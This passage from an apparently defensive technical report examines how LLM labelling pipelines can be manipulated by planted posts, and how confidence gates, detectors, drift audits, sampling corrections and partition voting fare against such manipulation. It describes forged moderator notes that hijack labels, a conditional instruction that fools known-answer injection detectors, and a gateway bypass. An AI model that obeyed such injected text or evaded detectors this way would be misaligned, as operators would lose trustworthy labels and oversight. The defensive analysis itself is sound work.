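*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 on Jev, using 12 kinds of attack on tasks such as sorting support requests and moderating posts. It included only questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack. When Jev was asked these questions again without an attack, its confidence stayed above the threshold on nearly all of them.

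Under attack, 41.3% of the answers had confidence below 0.8 and would have gone to a human reviewer. Another 13.8% were wrong but scored above 0.8, so software would have acted on them. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut these wrong actions to about 3% of attacked requests, but it sent 62% of the answers to reviewers, which would help an attacker who only wants to overload them.

These figures probably understate the risk from an attacker who knows about the gate. The search stopped once an answer was wrong by a modest margin, so it wasn't designed to make the model confident. Even so, the strongest methods produced wrong answers that passed the gate. When the input included a forged administrator's notice, 95.7% of Jev's confident answers were wrong.

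Models also fail in different ways. The open model Kev-4B took wrong automated actions on only 2.5% of attacked requests, but it sent about half of its answers to review. Decider-4B, another open model, sent only about a fifth to review but was confidently wrong on a third of the requests.

On some models, low confidence doesn't signal a hijacked label. *One Word Opens the Gate* examines small open models that decide whether to allow or block an action, and reports that a decision reversed by an attack was no less confident than the original. One reason may be that the original decisions were not confident either. On public datasets, one model's correct decisions to block had a median probability of only 0.57. Yao and colleagues report that sending the least confident 5% of clean traffic to review reduced the average rate of wrongly allowed actions under attack only from 60.1% to 56.7%.

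### Asking a second model, or asking again

An operator could instead label each post with two models and review the posts on which they disagree. Yao and colleagues tested this against the note that included the certainty sentence. A second online model read the same attacked articles and chose the attacker's topic for 99% to 100% of those that had hijacked the first model.

They also asked the same model again, with the question reworded and the options reordered. It chose the attacker's topic every time. A gate that raised an alarm when the two answers differed or the first had low confidence still missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks on Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash. On gpt-6-luna, the two wordings led to different answers on 7% of the clean calibration articles, so no confidence threshold could keep false alarms to 5%.

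Agreement between two answers is good evidence only if they would be wrong for different reasons. Two models will seldom choose the same wrong label by accident, but a forged note gives both of them the same reason to choose it. Asking a yes-or-no question about the chosen label has the same problem. After the note moved the sports article to world news, gpt-6-luna gave a probability of 0.99 that the article was about world news.

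A second model may do better against attacks tuned to the first. Xu and colleagues tuned background sentences to one model, and most of them did not produce the same wrong answer on another. Comparing two models' labels could therefore expose many of those attacks, but the operator would also have to review every disagreement that no attack caused. Such disagreements were so common among van Nuenen's four models that even comparing two would probably produce far too many to review.

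The second answer is more independent only if it draws on something the attacker didn't write. A model that sees only the customer's order record could not read a forged note in the complaint, but it might lack the information to choose a category.

### Detectors that read the post first

Prompt injection detectors check posts before the pipeline labels them. Most are small classifiers that return the probability that a text contains an injection. An operator can also use a general-purpose language model to judge the text.

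Known-answer detection checks whether a post contains injected instructions by testing whether a model follows them. The software gives a detection model a random key, tells it to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the post. If the model returns the key, the software treats the post as clean. If it returns something else, an instruction in the post has probably diverted it. DataSentinel, a version of this method, fine-tuned the detection model to be easier to divert and detected existing attacks almost perfectly.

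Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, showed why the method fails against an attacker who knows about it. The key stops being secret once the software puts it in the same prompt as the attacker's text. Their attack used a conditional instruction, which told the model to return the key if the prompt contained a detection request and to carry out the attacker's task otherwise. The detection model returned the key, so the post looked clean, and the main model then carried out the attacker's task. The detection rate fell as low as 1.5%, and the attacker's task succeeded up to 88% of the time. Making the detection model easier to divert also made it more likely to follow the conditional instruction.

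A false claim might get past known-answer detection without any such trick. A note saying that a moderator has already chosen the label contains no instruction that would stop the detection model from returning the key. This is an inference, because the attacks Choudhary and colleagues studied all contained instructions.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 small detectors and two general models acting as judges. The table shows the share of attacks that some of them caught when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts. AgentDojo contains records that software tools return to an AI agent, τ-bench customer-service records, and BIPIA emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

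| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

A detector's good score on one collection is a poor guide to its score on another. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA texts, which explains its score there. The training data also included most of the attack instructions used in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside customer-service records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Liu concludes that a detector works on texts that look like its training texts, so an operator should test detectors on their own posts.

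BIPIA's emails are probably the closest match to complaints, and most of the detectors did badly on that collection. Results also varied with the attack's goal. Like a label hijack, one group of BIPIA attacks changes how a model answers the question it was given. A small detector called Sheltron caught 87% of this group, while the Qwen judge caught 1%. Liu had asked the judge to look for unwanted actions, so asking about altered answers might have worked better.

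Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, found even lower detection rates at eBay. On 47,611 texts, two versions of Prompt Guard 2, Jev and a GPT-5.5 judge had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught 0.9% to 12.5% of the attacks. About 86% of the attacks came from BIPIA, which helps explain why Prompt Guard 2 did much worse here than on AgentDojo.

Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model did not fix this. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send more than 91.8% of the texts to the GPT-5.5 judge. It still blocked over 40% of the harmless texts, partly because Lan and colleagues had set the judge to put catching attacks above almost everything else.

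Some evidence suggests that a separate check can help. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 15 models on web pages containing injections. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection while doing its task, the same model recognised the attack when asked only to look for one. But even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest false alarm rate among the leading models, flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless pages.

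Liu's tests used fixed attacks from public collections, so the detection rates are upper limits for an attacker who adapts. An attacker can also avoid using commands. Hu and colleagues changed 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions by inserting a flawed argument for the wrong answer. The rate barely changed when they left out the few arguments containing words a simple command filter would catch.

Such an argument can also get past a detector that reads the post. Hu and colleagues tested a gateway that uses Jev to screen messages before they reach another model. The gateway rejected a message asking the model to play an AI without rules. When they kept that request but added an argument that the message only concerned the format of the answer, the gateway let it through in all three trials.

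### A week of alarms

In the running example, a gate with a 5% false alarm rate flags 500 of the 10,000 genuine posts. If all 100 planted posts hijack their labels and the gate misses 51% to 70% of them, it catches 30 to 49. Reviewers must then check 530 to 549 flagged posts, of which only 6% to 9% are planted. If the added text also includes a claim of certainty, at most one of the roughly 500 flagged posts is planted.

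A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag only 100 genuine posts. The table compares the gate with the best detector on AgentDojo and the best in the eBay study. The detection rates were measured on other kinds of text, so they only illustrate the range.

| Check | Planted posts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, plain note | 30–49 | 500 | 6–9% |
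| Gate, note with certainty sentence | 0–1 | 500 | Under 1% |
| Detector that catches 82% | 82 | 100 | 45% |
| Detector that catches 12.5% | 12–13 | 100 | 11% |

Few of the alarms are real, partly because the attacker planted few posts. If there were only ten, the gate would catch three to five of them and still raise the same 500 false alarms.

Catching some of the planted posts still reduces the damage. If reviewers correct every hijacked label that the gate sends them, 51 to 70 of the 100 hijacks remain. The target category then grows by 10% to 14% instead of 20%.

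## How can an audit tell manipulated labels from real change?

An audit can usually tell whether a change in the labels came from the pipeline or from the incoming posts, but telling whether the posts are honest is much harder.

Label drift is a change over time in how often the pipeline assigns a label or which posts it assigns the label to, whatever the cause. If a category grows from 500 posts one week to 600 the next, people may really be writing more about the subject. The operator may also have changed the prompt, a provider may have changed the model, or a new version of the taxonomy may have moved posts in from other categories. Another possible cause is that someone is manipulating the input.

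*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) points out that most definitions of drift cover any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, without identifying which part of the process behind the data has changed. A chart of weekly counts likewise shows a change but not its cause. To find the cause, the operator has to keep some parts of the pipeline fixed while the others vary.

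| Cause | Reclassify a reference set | Label the same posts under both taxonomies | Have people label a random sample of new posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world changed | No change | No difference | Usual error rate, different shares |
| The model or prompt changed | Labels change | No difference | Error rate may change in any category |
| The taxonomy changed | Labels change | Counts differ | Usual error rate under the new definitions |
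| New posts contain injected text | No change | No difference | More errors, mostly in the target category |
| New posts are invented but contain no injection | No change | No difference | Usual error rate, different shares |

The first and last rows are identical. If the model correctly labels an invented complaint about a late parcel, a human reviewer will agree with the label, so no test based on labels can distinguish the complaint from a real one.

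### Reclassifying a reference set

A reference set is a fixed collection of posts with trusted labels, which the operator runs through the pipeline again at intervals. The posts stay the same, so a lasting change in their labels must come from the pipeline. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running LLM systems safely, gives a simple measure of such changes:

*D* = the probability that *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*),

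where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* of the system chooses for item *x*. For a classifier, *D* is the share of reference posts whose label differs between two versions. A value above zero isn't necessarily bad, because an update may correct old mistakes, but it tells the operator which posts to inspect. Some models also give slightly different answers on every run, so the operator should first run one version twice to see how large *D* is when nothing has changed.

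An operator who hasn't changed the pipeline still needs this check. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers change a model's weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address customers use to reach it. The paper cites 2023 measurements in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months, although the version hadn't changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model named in an operator's compliance documents may therefore not be the one in use.

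Some providers return the probabilities of the tokens a model generates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that tracking these probabilities can reveal a change to the model as small as a single step of fine-tuning. An operator who detects such a change would still need the reference set to see whether it affected the labels.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends freezing a representative sample at the start of a study. Its example monitoring log tracks κ, which measures agreement with human labels beyond chance. In that example, a fall from 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update passes, but a fall to 0.53 the following month triggers a warning.

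The reference set has to be fairly large to catch subtle changes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this on models that score the quality of texts, a different task from sorting posts by topic. In each run, the model scored 1,200 new texts and, after every fifth one, rescored one of 200 reference texts that people had already scored. At text 300, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which changed the average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With only 50 reference texts, and one rescored after every 20 new texts, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The second setup also collected far fewer reference scores, so the size of the set doesn't explain the whole difference.

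If an operator repeats a test with a 5% false alarm rate often enough, it will eventually raise a false alarm. When Li ran an ordinary significance test on recent scores after every new observation, it raised an alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other, although nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each reference score by

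1 + λ × (usual gap − current gap),

where the gap is the difference between the model's score and the human score, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses before it sees the new score. If nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so the stake has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the operator looks. A stake of 20 therefore gives a lifetime false alarm rate of at most 5% for a single test. This version detects a fall in the gap, and reversing the sign detects a rise.

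Drift in the incoming texts cannot affect scores on fixed reference texts, so the test isolates the model well. For the same reason, it can't detect injected text in new posts. Injected text could control the labels of all 100 planted posts in the running example without changing any label in the reference set.

Reference posts can reveal manipulation if planted posts have changed the pipeline's saved state. A planted topic name or a falsely labelled stored example may affect how the model labels the reference posts too. The operator can rerun these posts with the same model and an earlier copy of the saved state. If the old labels return, the change in state caused the change in labels.

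### Comparing two versions of the taxonomy

When several parts of a pipeline change in the same week, the operator can separate their effects by relabeling the same posts, adding one change at a time. Suppose a category for late deliveries grows from 500 posts to 640 in a week when both the model and the taxonomy changed. The operator relabels the previous week's posts twice, first with the new model and the old taxonomy, then with the new model and the new taxonomy.

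| Posts | Model | Taxonomy | Posts in category | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week's | Old | Old | 500 | |
| Last week's | New | Old | 510 | +10 from the model |
| Last week's | New | New | 540 | +30 from the taxonomy |
| This week's | New | New | 640 | +100 from the posts |

Only the last 100 could reflect what people wrote this week. The exact split between model and taxonomy can depend on which one the operator changes first. The first row is already on file, so the method works even if the provider has withdrawn the old model.

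*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at Pinterest. An LLM labels random samples of content every day so the team can estimate how much of what users see breaks the company's rules. The team saves each version of its policies and prompts, and periodically relabels older content so that figures from different periods remain comparable.

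An unexplained change in the taxonomy needs a further check, because planted posts may have caused it. Comparing versions will show that a definition has widened and which posts moved as a result. To find out why it widened, the operator needs a record of the posts that led the model to propose the revision. If those posts all came from three new accounts, the operator should examine the revision more closely.

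### Comparing how often each label appears

Once the operator has ruled out changes in the model and taxonomy, the next step is to see whether the counts have changed by more than chance. The chi-squared statistic compares the observed count *O* in each category with the count *E* that past shares would predict:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*.

With 20 categories, the chi-square statistic averages 19 from random variation alone. The 100 planted posts in the running example add about 19, for a total of about 38. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 30.1, so the test would raise an alarm in about three weeks out of four. This assumes that people post independently and that the operator knows each category's usual share precisely. If the operator compares just one week with another, the chance of an alarm falls to about one in three.

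Banks use a similar measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define it as

PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P*/*q*),

where *q* is a category's old share and *P* its new one. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026) puts the upper limit at 0.2 instead.

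By either rule, the PSI would miss the attack in the running example, where its value is only 0.0017. Reaching 0.1 would take more than 1,000 planted posts, enough to triple the category. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the fixed limits also do not depend on the number of posts or categories. And the index becomes infinite if a category is present in one period but absent from the other, so in a pipeline that creates new categories, it would fail in the week a planted category first appeared.

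Significance tests have the opposite weakness on large samples, where they flag trivial changes. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although few people would consider the change important.

An operator who expects manipulation of a single category should monitor each category separately. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss measuring the largest relative change in any category, max |*P* − *q*| / *q*, which is 0.19 in the running example. Small categories can easily exceed a limit on relative change by chance, so the limit should allow for category size. A category of 500 posts normally varies by about 22 either way, so an increase of 100 stands out. Li found that a monitor combining all topics never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, while separate monitors for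 each topic did.

Comparing each week with a fixed earlier period, rather than with the week before, helps expose a slow-growing attack, but real changes also build up over time. An audit can't determine the cause of a change from any of these statistics.

### Correcting counts from the classifier's known errors

If the operator knows how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can use its labels to estimate the true share of posts in each category. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model that finds pneumonia in 0.1% of patients in summer and 5% in January. The model's error rates make it possible to estimate how many of the new patients have pneumonia without examining them.

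The method starts with a table of errors, called a confusion matrix. Each entry *C*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives label *i* to an item that belongs in category *j*. The observed shares *m* and the true shares *s* are then related by

*m* = *C* × *s*, and so *s* = *C*⁻¹ × *m*.

The inverse *C*⁻¹ doesn't exist if the classifier can't tell two categories apart. For a single category, the calculation reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Dobi and colleagues use at Pinterest:

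true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the share of the category's own posts that the classifier finds and *f* is the share of other posts that it wrongly adds.

Lipton and colleagues assume that the sizes of the true categories change but the posts within each one look the same as before. If so, the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates as in the calibration data. An attacker who injects text breaks this assumption, because the text in the planted posts causes the classifier to put them in the wrong category far more often than usual.

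The correction can then make the count worse. Suppose 500 of the week's 10,000 genuine posts belong in a category. The classifier finds 450 of them and wrongly adds 50 others, so *r* is 90% and *f* is about 0.53%. Without planted posts, it reports 500 posts, and the correction leaves that number unchanged. Now suppose the classifier also gives this label to 100 planted posts that belong elsewhere. It reports 600 posts out of 10,100, or 5.94%. The correction raises this to 6.05%, or 611 posts, although only 500 belong in the category.

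Fake complaints that contain no prompt injection usually don't violate the correction's assumption. The correction then gives an accurate count of posts about late parcels, but that count includes the fake ones.

### Correcting counts with a fresh human sample

A safer correction uses human labels on a random sample of the same week's posts, so that any hijacked labels have the same chance of appearing in the sample as other posts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's labels on all the posts and subtract the average error in the sample:

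corrected share = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ).

Here *f* is 1 if the model puts a post in the category and 0 if it doesn't, *Y* is the same for the human label, *N* is the number of posts with model labels, and *n* is the number in the human sample. The 95% confidence interval is

± 1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*)/*n* + variance of *f*/*N*).

The second term drops out if the operator only wants to describe this week's posts, because the model has labelled all of them. The interval is narrower when the model agrees better with people, but the estimate is right on average even if the model is badly wrong.

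In the running example, the model now puts 150 posts in the category that don't belong there and leaves out 50 that do. With a random sample of 300, the corrected share averages the true 4.95%, with a margin of about 1.6 percentage points. Human labels alone would give a margin of 2.4 points. But even the 1.6-point interval includes the inflated 5.94%, so this sample would normally be too small to prove that anything was wrong. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 700 labels.

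Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea one post at a time. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with

*g* + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − *g*),

where *g* is a prediction of the human label, *R* is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the operator chose the post for human labelling. In the simplest version, *g* is just the LLM's label. If people read 100 of 10,000 posts, π is 0.01 and every correction counts 100 times. If they read 300 of 10,100, each hijacked label they find takes about 34 off the category's count. An average sample contains three hijacks, which together take off about 100. A sample that happened to contain one or six would take off 34 or 202, which is why the interval is so wide.

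Egami and colleagues require only that the operator knows π, each post's probability of being selected for review, and that it is never zero. This probability can therefore depend on the model's label, so the operator can sample more heavily from a suspicious category. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 600 posts in the enlarged category and 300 of the other 9,500. The margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for 600 posts chosen at random. The 0.8-point margin is usually narrow enough to exclude the inflated figure.

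*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's labels by an adjustable weight. The estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance. A weight of zero removes the model's labels from the estimate, and a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one from human labels alone. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists free packages for both corrections, ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

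These corrections guard against false findings better than against missed ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that some of them increased the risk of missing a real effect, or getting its direction wrong, by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and LLM labels. A corrected count that shows no clear change may therefore be too imprecise to reveal a real one.

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form also assumes that the human-labeled sample and the other posts come from the same distribution. Last month's sample doesn't meet this condition if the attack began this week. An attacker may also be able to avoid the sample, for example by planting posts on Tuesday if reviewers always read Monday's posts. The operator should therefore sample at random, and should use the pipeline's saved copies because the attacker may have deleted posts from the live website.

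Dobi and colleagues send people a random subsample of the items the LLM labels each day. They watch false positives most closely because these can outnumber the real cases in a rare category. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of what it flags is wrong. When an alarm goes off, they rerun the labelling on the same items and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts. A forged review note would probably distort the label again in the rerun, but the experts could catch the attack when they read the item.

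### How many posts do people need to read?

A small random sample of the whole week's posts will almost certainly miss the attack in the running example. Reviewers who read 300 of the 10,100 posts will see about three planted ones. A classifier with a 10% error rate makes about 30 mistakes in 300 ordinary posts, and that number varies by about five from one sample to the next, so three more errors would not be noticeable. Reviewers would need to read about 7,000 posts to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise in the overall error rate.

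The same effort works far better on the category that has grown. If reviewers check a random 300 of its 600 posts, about 50 will be planted. If the attack caused all of them to be mislabeled, reviewers will find about 75 errors (50 planted posts and 25 ordinary mistakes) instead of the usual 30.

| Posts read | Planted posts in sample | Usual errors | Errors during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from the whole week | 3 | 30 | 33 |
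| 80 from the enlarged category | 13 | 8 | 20 |
| 300 from the enlarged category | 50 | 30 | 75 |

Even 80 posts from the enlarged category would usually be enough. An operator who didn't know which category to suspect could read 80 from each of the 20, which would take 1,600 human labels a week. Using the counts to choose which category to read takes fewer labels, but this won't work if the attacker's additions offset a real fall in the category.

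Human disagreement weakens the signal. The two researchers who checked labels for Rowe and colleagues disagreed on 28% of posts. If reviewers disagreed with the model that often, they would reject about 85 of 300 ordinary labels in the enlarged category and about 121 of 300 during the attack. The difference is still clear, but it would shrink if the attacker had moved posts into a plausible neighbouring category, where reviewers might accept the label.

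A high error rate can come from manipulation, or from a real event that brings in posts the classifier handles badly because their subject is unfamiliar. To tell which, reviewers have to look at what the mislabelled posts have in common. If many of them claim that a moderator has already chosen the label, manipulation is fairly clearly the cause. Reviewers should read the text exactly as the model received it, including anything a normal screen would hide.

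### Can a drift detector recognise an attack?

In data stream research, concept drift means changes in the data that a model has to adapt to. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) argue that existing detectors can't tell real drift from drift an attacker has manufactured. These detectors measure how much new data differs from old data, and either kind of drift can produce a large difference.

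Korycki and Krawczyk describe two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker adds individual corrupted items, such as examples with false labels. This may not set off a false alarm, but it can interfere with the classifier's response to a real change. In the other, the attacker adds a group of items that together look like a real new concept. A batch of complaints about the same invented fault would be an example, and a detector for isolated oddities won't find it. Either kind can also waste human labellers' time, because the planted items look new and worth checking.

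Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data. It signals drift when the pattern of its reconstruction errors on new batches changes. Two modifications reduce the influence of items that look corrupted. The researchers tested the detector on 12 data streams, including records of network intrusions and particle physics. They either gave false labels to 5% to 25% of the items or inserted 10 to 100 artificial concepts of 250 items each. Classifiers using this detector stayed more accurate than those using five established ones, and their accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream when 25% of the items had false labels.

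The experiment gives only limited support for using such a detector on a taxonomy. Korycki and Krawczyk chose the false labels at random and generated the false concepts with software, so no attacker was adapting to the detector. They also judged detectors mainly by the classifier's accuracy, which doesn't show how often a detector correctly identifies a change as an attack. They expect attacks to come in bursts and make up a small share of the data. The first reports of a real fault could look the same, so a detector that discounts small, unusual groups might suppress them.

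*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) suggests another way to distinguish manipulation from real change, based on the fact that an attacker's changes depend on the targeted classifier and natural changes don't. An operator could also count posts with a second method that the attacker is unlikely to have targeted, such as a simple classifier based on word frequencies, which doesn't interpret instructions or forged notes. If the LLM's count for fraud rises by 20% and the simple classifier's count stays flat, injected text is a possible explanation. Nobody seems to have tested this on planted posts, and an attacker could defeat it by adding typical fraud vocabulary.

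Data may have changed even if a drift detector raises no alarm. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that commonly used detection methods miss some patterns of drift.

### Who posted, when, and in what words

Information about the authors can expose invented complaints that the model labels correctly. The simplest check is to count authors as well as posts. Suppose 500 people wrote the 500 genuine posts in a category, and an attacker adds 100 more from five accounts. The number of posts rises by 20%, but the number of authors rises by only 1%. This check fails if the attacker uses 100 accounts. The operator can then look at each account's age and whether its posts cover anything else, although compromised accounts of real people would pass both checks.

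Timing can also reveal planted posts, but not reliably. A category with 500 posts a week receives about three an hour, so 100 planted posts arriving within two hours are obvious. Spread evenly over the week, they add less than one an hour. A burst can also have an innocent cause, since a broken-down delivery van may produce dozens of complaints in an afternoon.

Software can look for near-duplicates by measuring how close each post's embedding is to its nearest neighbour and comparing the results with earlier weeks. This catches posts that differ only in their synonyms, which a search for identical wording would miss. It can also flag honest posts, such as letters that a consumer group has drafted for its members. An attacker can make planted posts harder to find by having a language model write 100 complaints that differ in both wording and detail.

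A burst of similar posts from new accounts is more suspicious than any one of those features alone, but it doesn't prove that the complaint is false.

Order and delivery records provide better evidence. In the running example, a random sample of 50 posts from the enlarged category would include about eight invented complaints, and a clerk could look up all 50 orders in an afternoon. An operator who sorts anonymous posts from a public forum has no such records and may not be able to tell a well-disguised campaign from a real change in what people are saying.

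## How can an operator limit and undo the damage?

An operator who can't tell planted posts from honest ones can still limit how much any one author can affect the results, and can keep enough records to reverse a change later. But a limit strict enough to stop a determined attacker will also hold back some genuine complaints. Most of the evidence for such limits comes from research on image classifiers and privacy. Nobody seems to have tested them against an attacker trying to change an LLM taxonomy.

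### Capping what one author can add

The simplest limit is to cap how many posts from one author count towards a category each week. In the running example, an attacker adds 100 planted posts to a category of 500.

| Weekly cap per author | Accounts needed for 100 posts | Growth caused by five accounts | Furthest five accounts can drag the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 0.2 *r* |
| 5 posts | 20 | 5% | 0.05 *r* |
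| 2 posts | 50 | 2% | 0.02 *r* |
| 1 post | 100 | 1% | 0.01 *r* |

The last column applies to a pipeline that saves its cluster centres, and *r* is the radius within which a category accepts posts. The column uses the limit from *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, which depends on the attacker's share of accepted posts. A cap lowers that share, so it protects the centre as well as the count.

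A cap on posts per account gives little protection if accounts are cheap. If accounts cost ten cents each, a cap of one post per account raises the cost of a 100-post attack from ten cents to $10. Attackers may not even need to buy accounts. Annamalai and colleagues assume that their attacker can open accounts by hand or automatically, and the people who faked Twitter trends borrowed the accounts of real users.

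An operator can count only posts linked to an order number, so that 100 planted complaints require 100 purchases. A public forum has no equivalent check. The operator could ignore posts from accounts less than a month old, but an attacker can open accounts early and wait, and the rule would also exclude honest people who join to report a new fault.

### Stricter rules for new categories

A new category can affect every later post, so it should need more support than a label does. The operator might require posts from 50 different authors, spread over several days, and have a person read a random sample of them before the category goes into use. The operator could also count near-duplicates as one post, so that an attacker can't reach 50 by pasting the same text into 50 accounts, though the attacker could still reword it each time.

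Human approval works best when the reviewer checks clusters against sources outside the posts. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google grouped 2.1 million conversations about making and editing images. For viral images, staff read the clusters' titles and summaries and kept only those that matched trends they had found in the press, on social media or in blog posts. They did this to find viral trends, but the same check would remove a planted topic that existed only in the conversations. It would also remove a real trend that nobody had reported yet.

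Small categories need the tightest limits. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated online reviews and found that a single malicious reviewer did the most damage where there were few earlier honest reviews. A category only a few days old likewise has few honest posts.

### Medians and trimmed averages

If a cluster's centre is the average of its posts, a single extreme post can pull it any distance. An operator can instead use the median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the posts, or a trimmed average, which drops the posts furthest from the last trusted centre and averages the rest.

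The table shows how far 100 planted posts move the centre of 500 genuine ones. The calculation assumes that the genuine posts all lie one unit from their centre, spread evenly in a space of many dimensions, and that trimming removes the furthest fifth of posts.

| Distance of planted posts | Average moves | Median moves | Trimmed average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
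| 5 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0 |

Both methods work against planted posts that are far from everything else, but not against planted posts as close to the centre as ordinary ones. In that case the median does slightly worse than the average. Believable fake complaints will usually be that close. Trimming can also keep the centre from following a real change, because the first honest posts about a new kind of problem may be the furthest out.

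### Partition voting

Partition voting provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on spotting unusual items. Levine and Feizi designed it in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) for classifiers trained on labelled examples, some of which an attacker may have planted.

1. Software uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns each example into a number, to assign the example to one of several parts. Adding an example never moves the others.
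2. The operator trains a separate classifier on each part.
3. Every classifier votes on each new item, and the label with the most votes wins.

Each planted example lands in one part and can spoil only that part's classifier. So *k* planted examples can change at most *k* votes, even if the attacker controls those votes completely. A changed vote can take one from the winner and give one to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The winner therefore can't change if

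winner's votes − runner-up's votes ≥ 2*k* + 1.

A lead of exactly 2*k* is also enough if the rule for ties favours the winner. The guarantee can cover at most half as many planted examples as there are parts.

The method lowers accuracy because each classifier learns from a small share of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on images. The last column below shows how many training images an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test images still labeled correctly.

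| Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs, ten kinds of object | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| 39,209 traffic signs, 43 kinds | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger guarantee in principle, but on the harder tasks it made the classifiers so inaccurate that the guarantee shrank. The traffic-sign task is probably the best guide to a taxonomy with many categories. On that task, the method withstood changes equal to about 0.05% of the data, far less than the 1% of posts that are planted in the running example.

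If an operator split that week's 10,100 posts into parts and trained a classifier on each, they would need a lead of 201 votes, and therefore more than 200 parts, to withstand 100 planted posts. With 250 parts, each classifier would learn 20 categories from about 40 posts. Assigning posts to parts by author would make more sense. Five accounts could then spoil at most five parts, however much they posted, so a lead of 11 votes would be enough. The operator could use 25 parts of about 400 posts each. This adaptation follows from the same reasoning, but its protection depends on how many accounts the attacker controls, as a cap's does.

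Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can change labels but not the items themselves. With 1,000 parts, it classified 89% of the photographs correctly and withstood 392 false labels. This version might suit a pipeline that learns from users' reports of wrong labels, provided the posts themselves are genuine.

Later work suggests only modest room for improvement. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

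### Voting on the output of a language model

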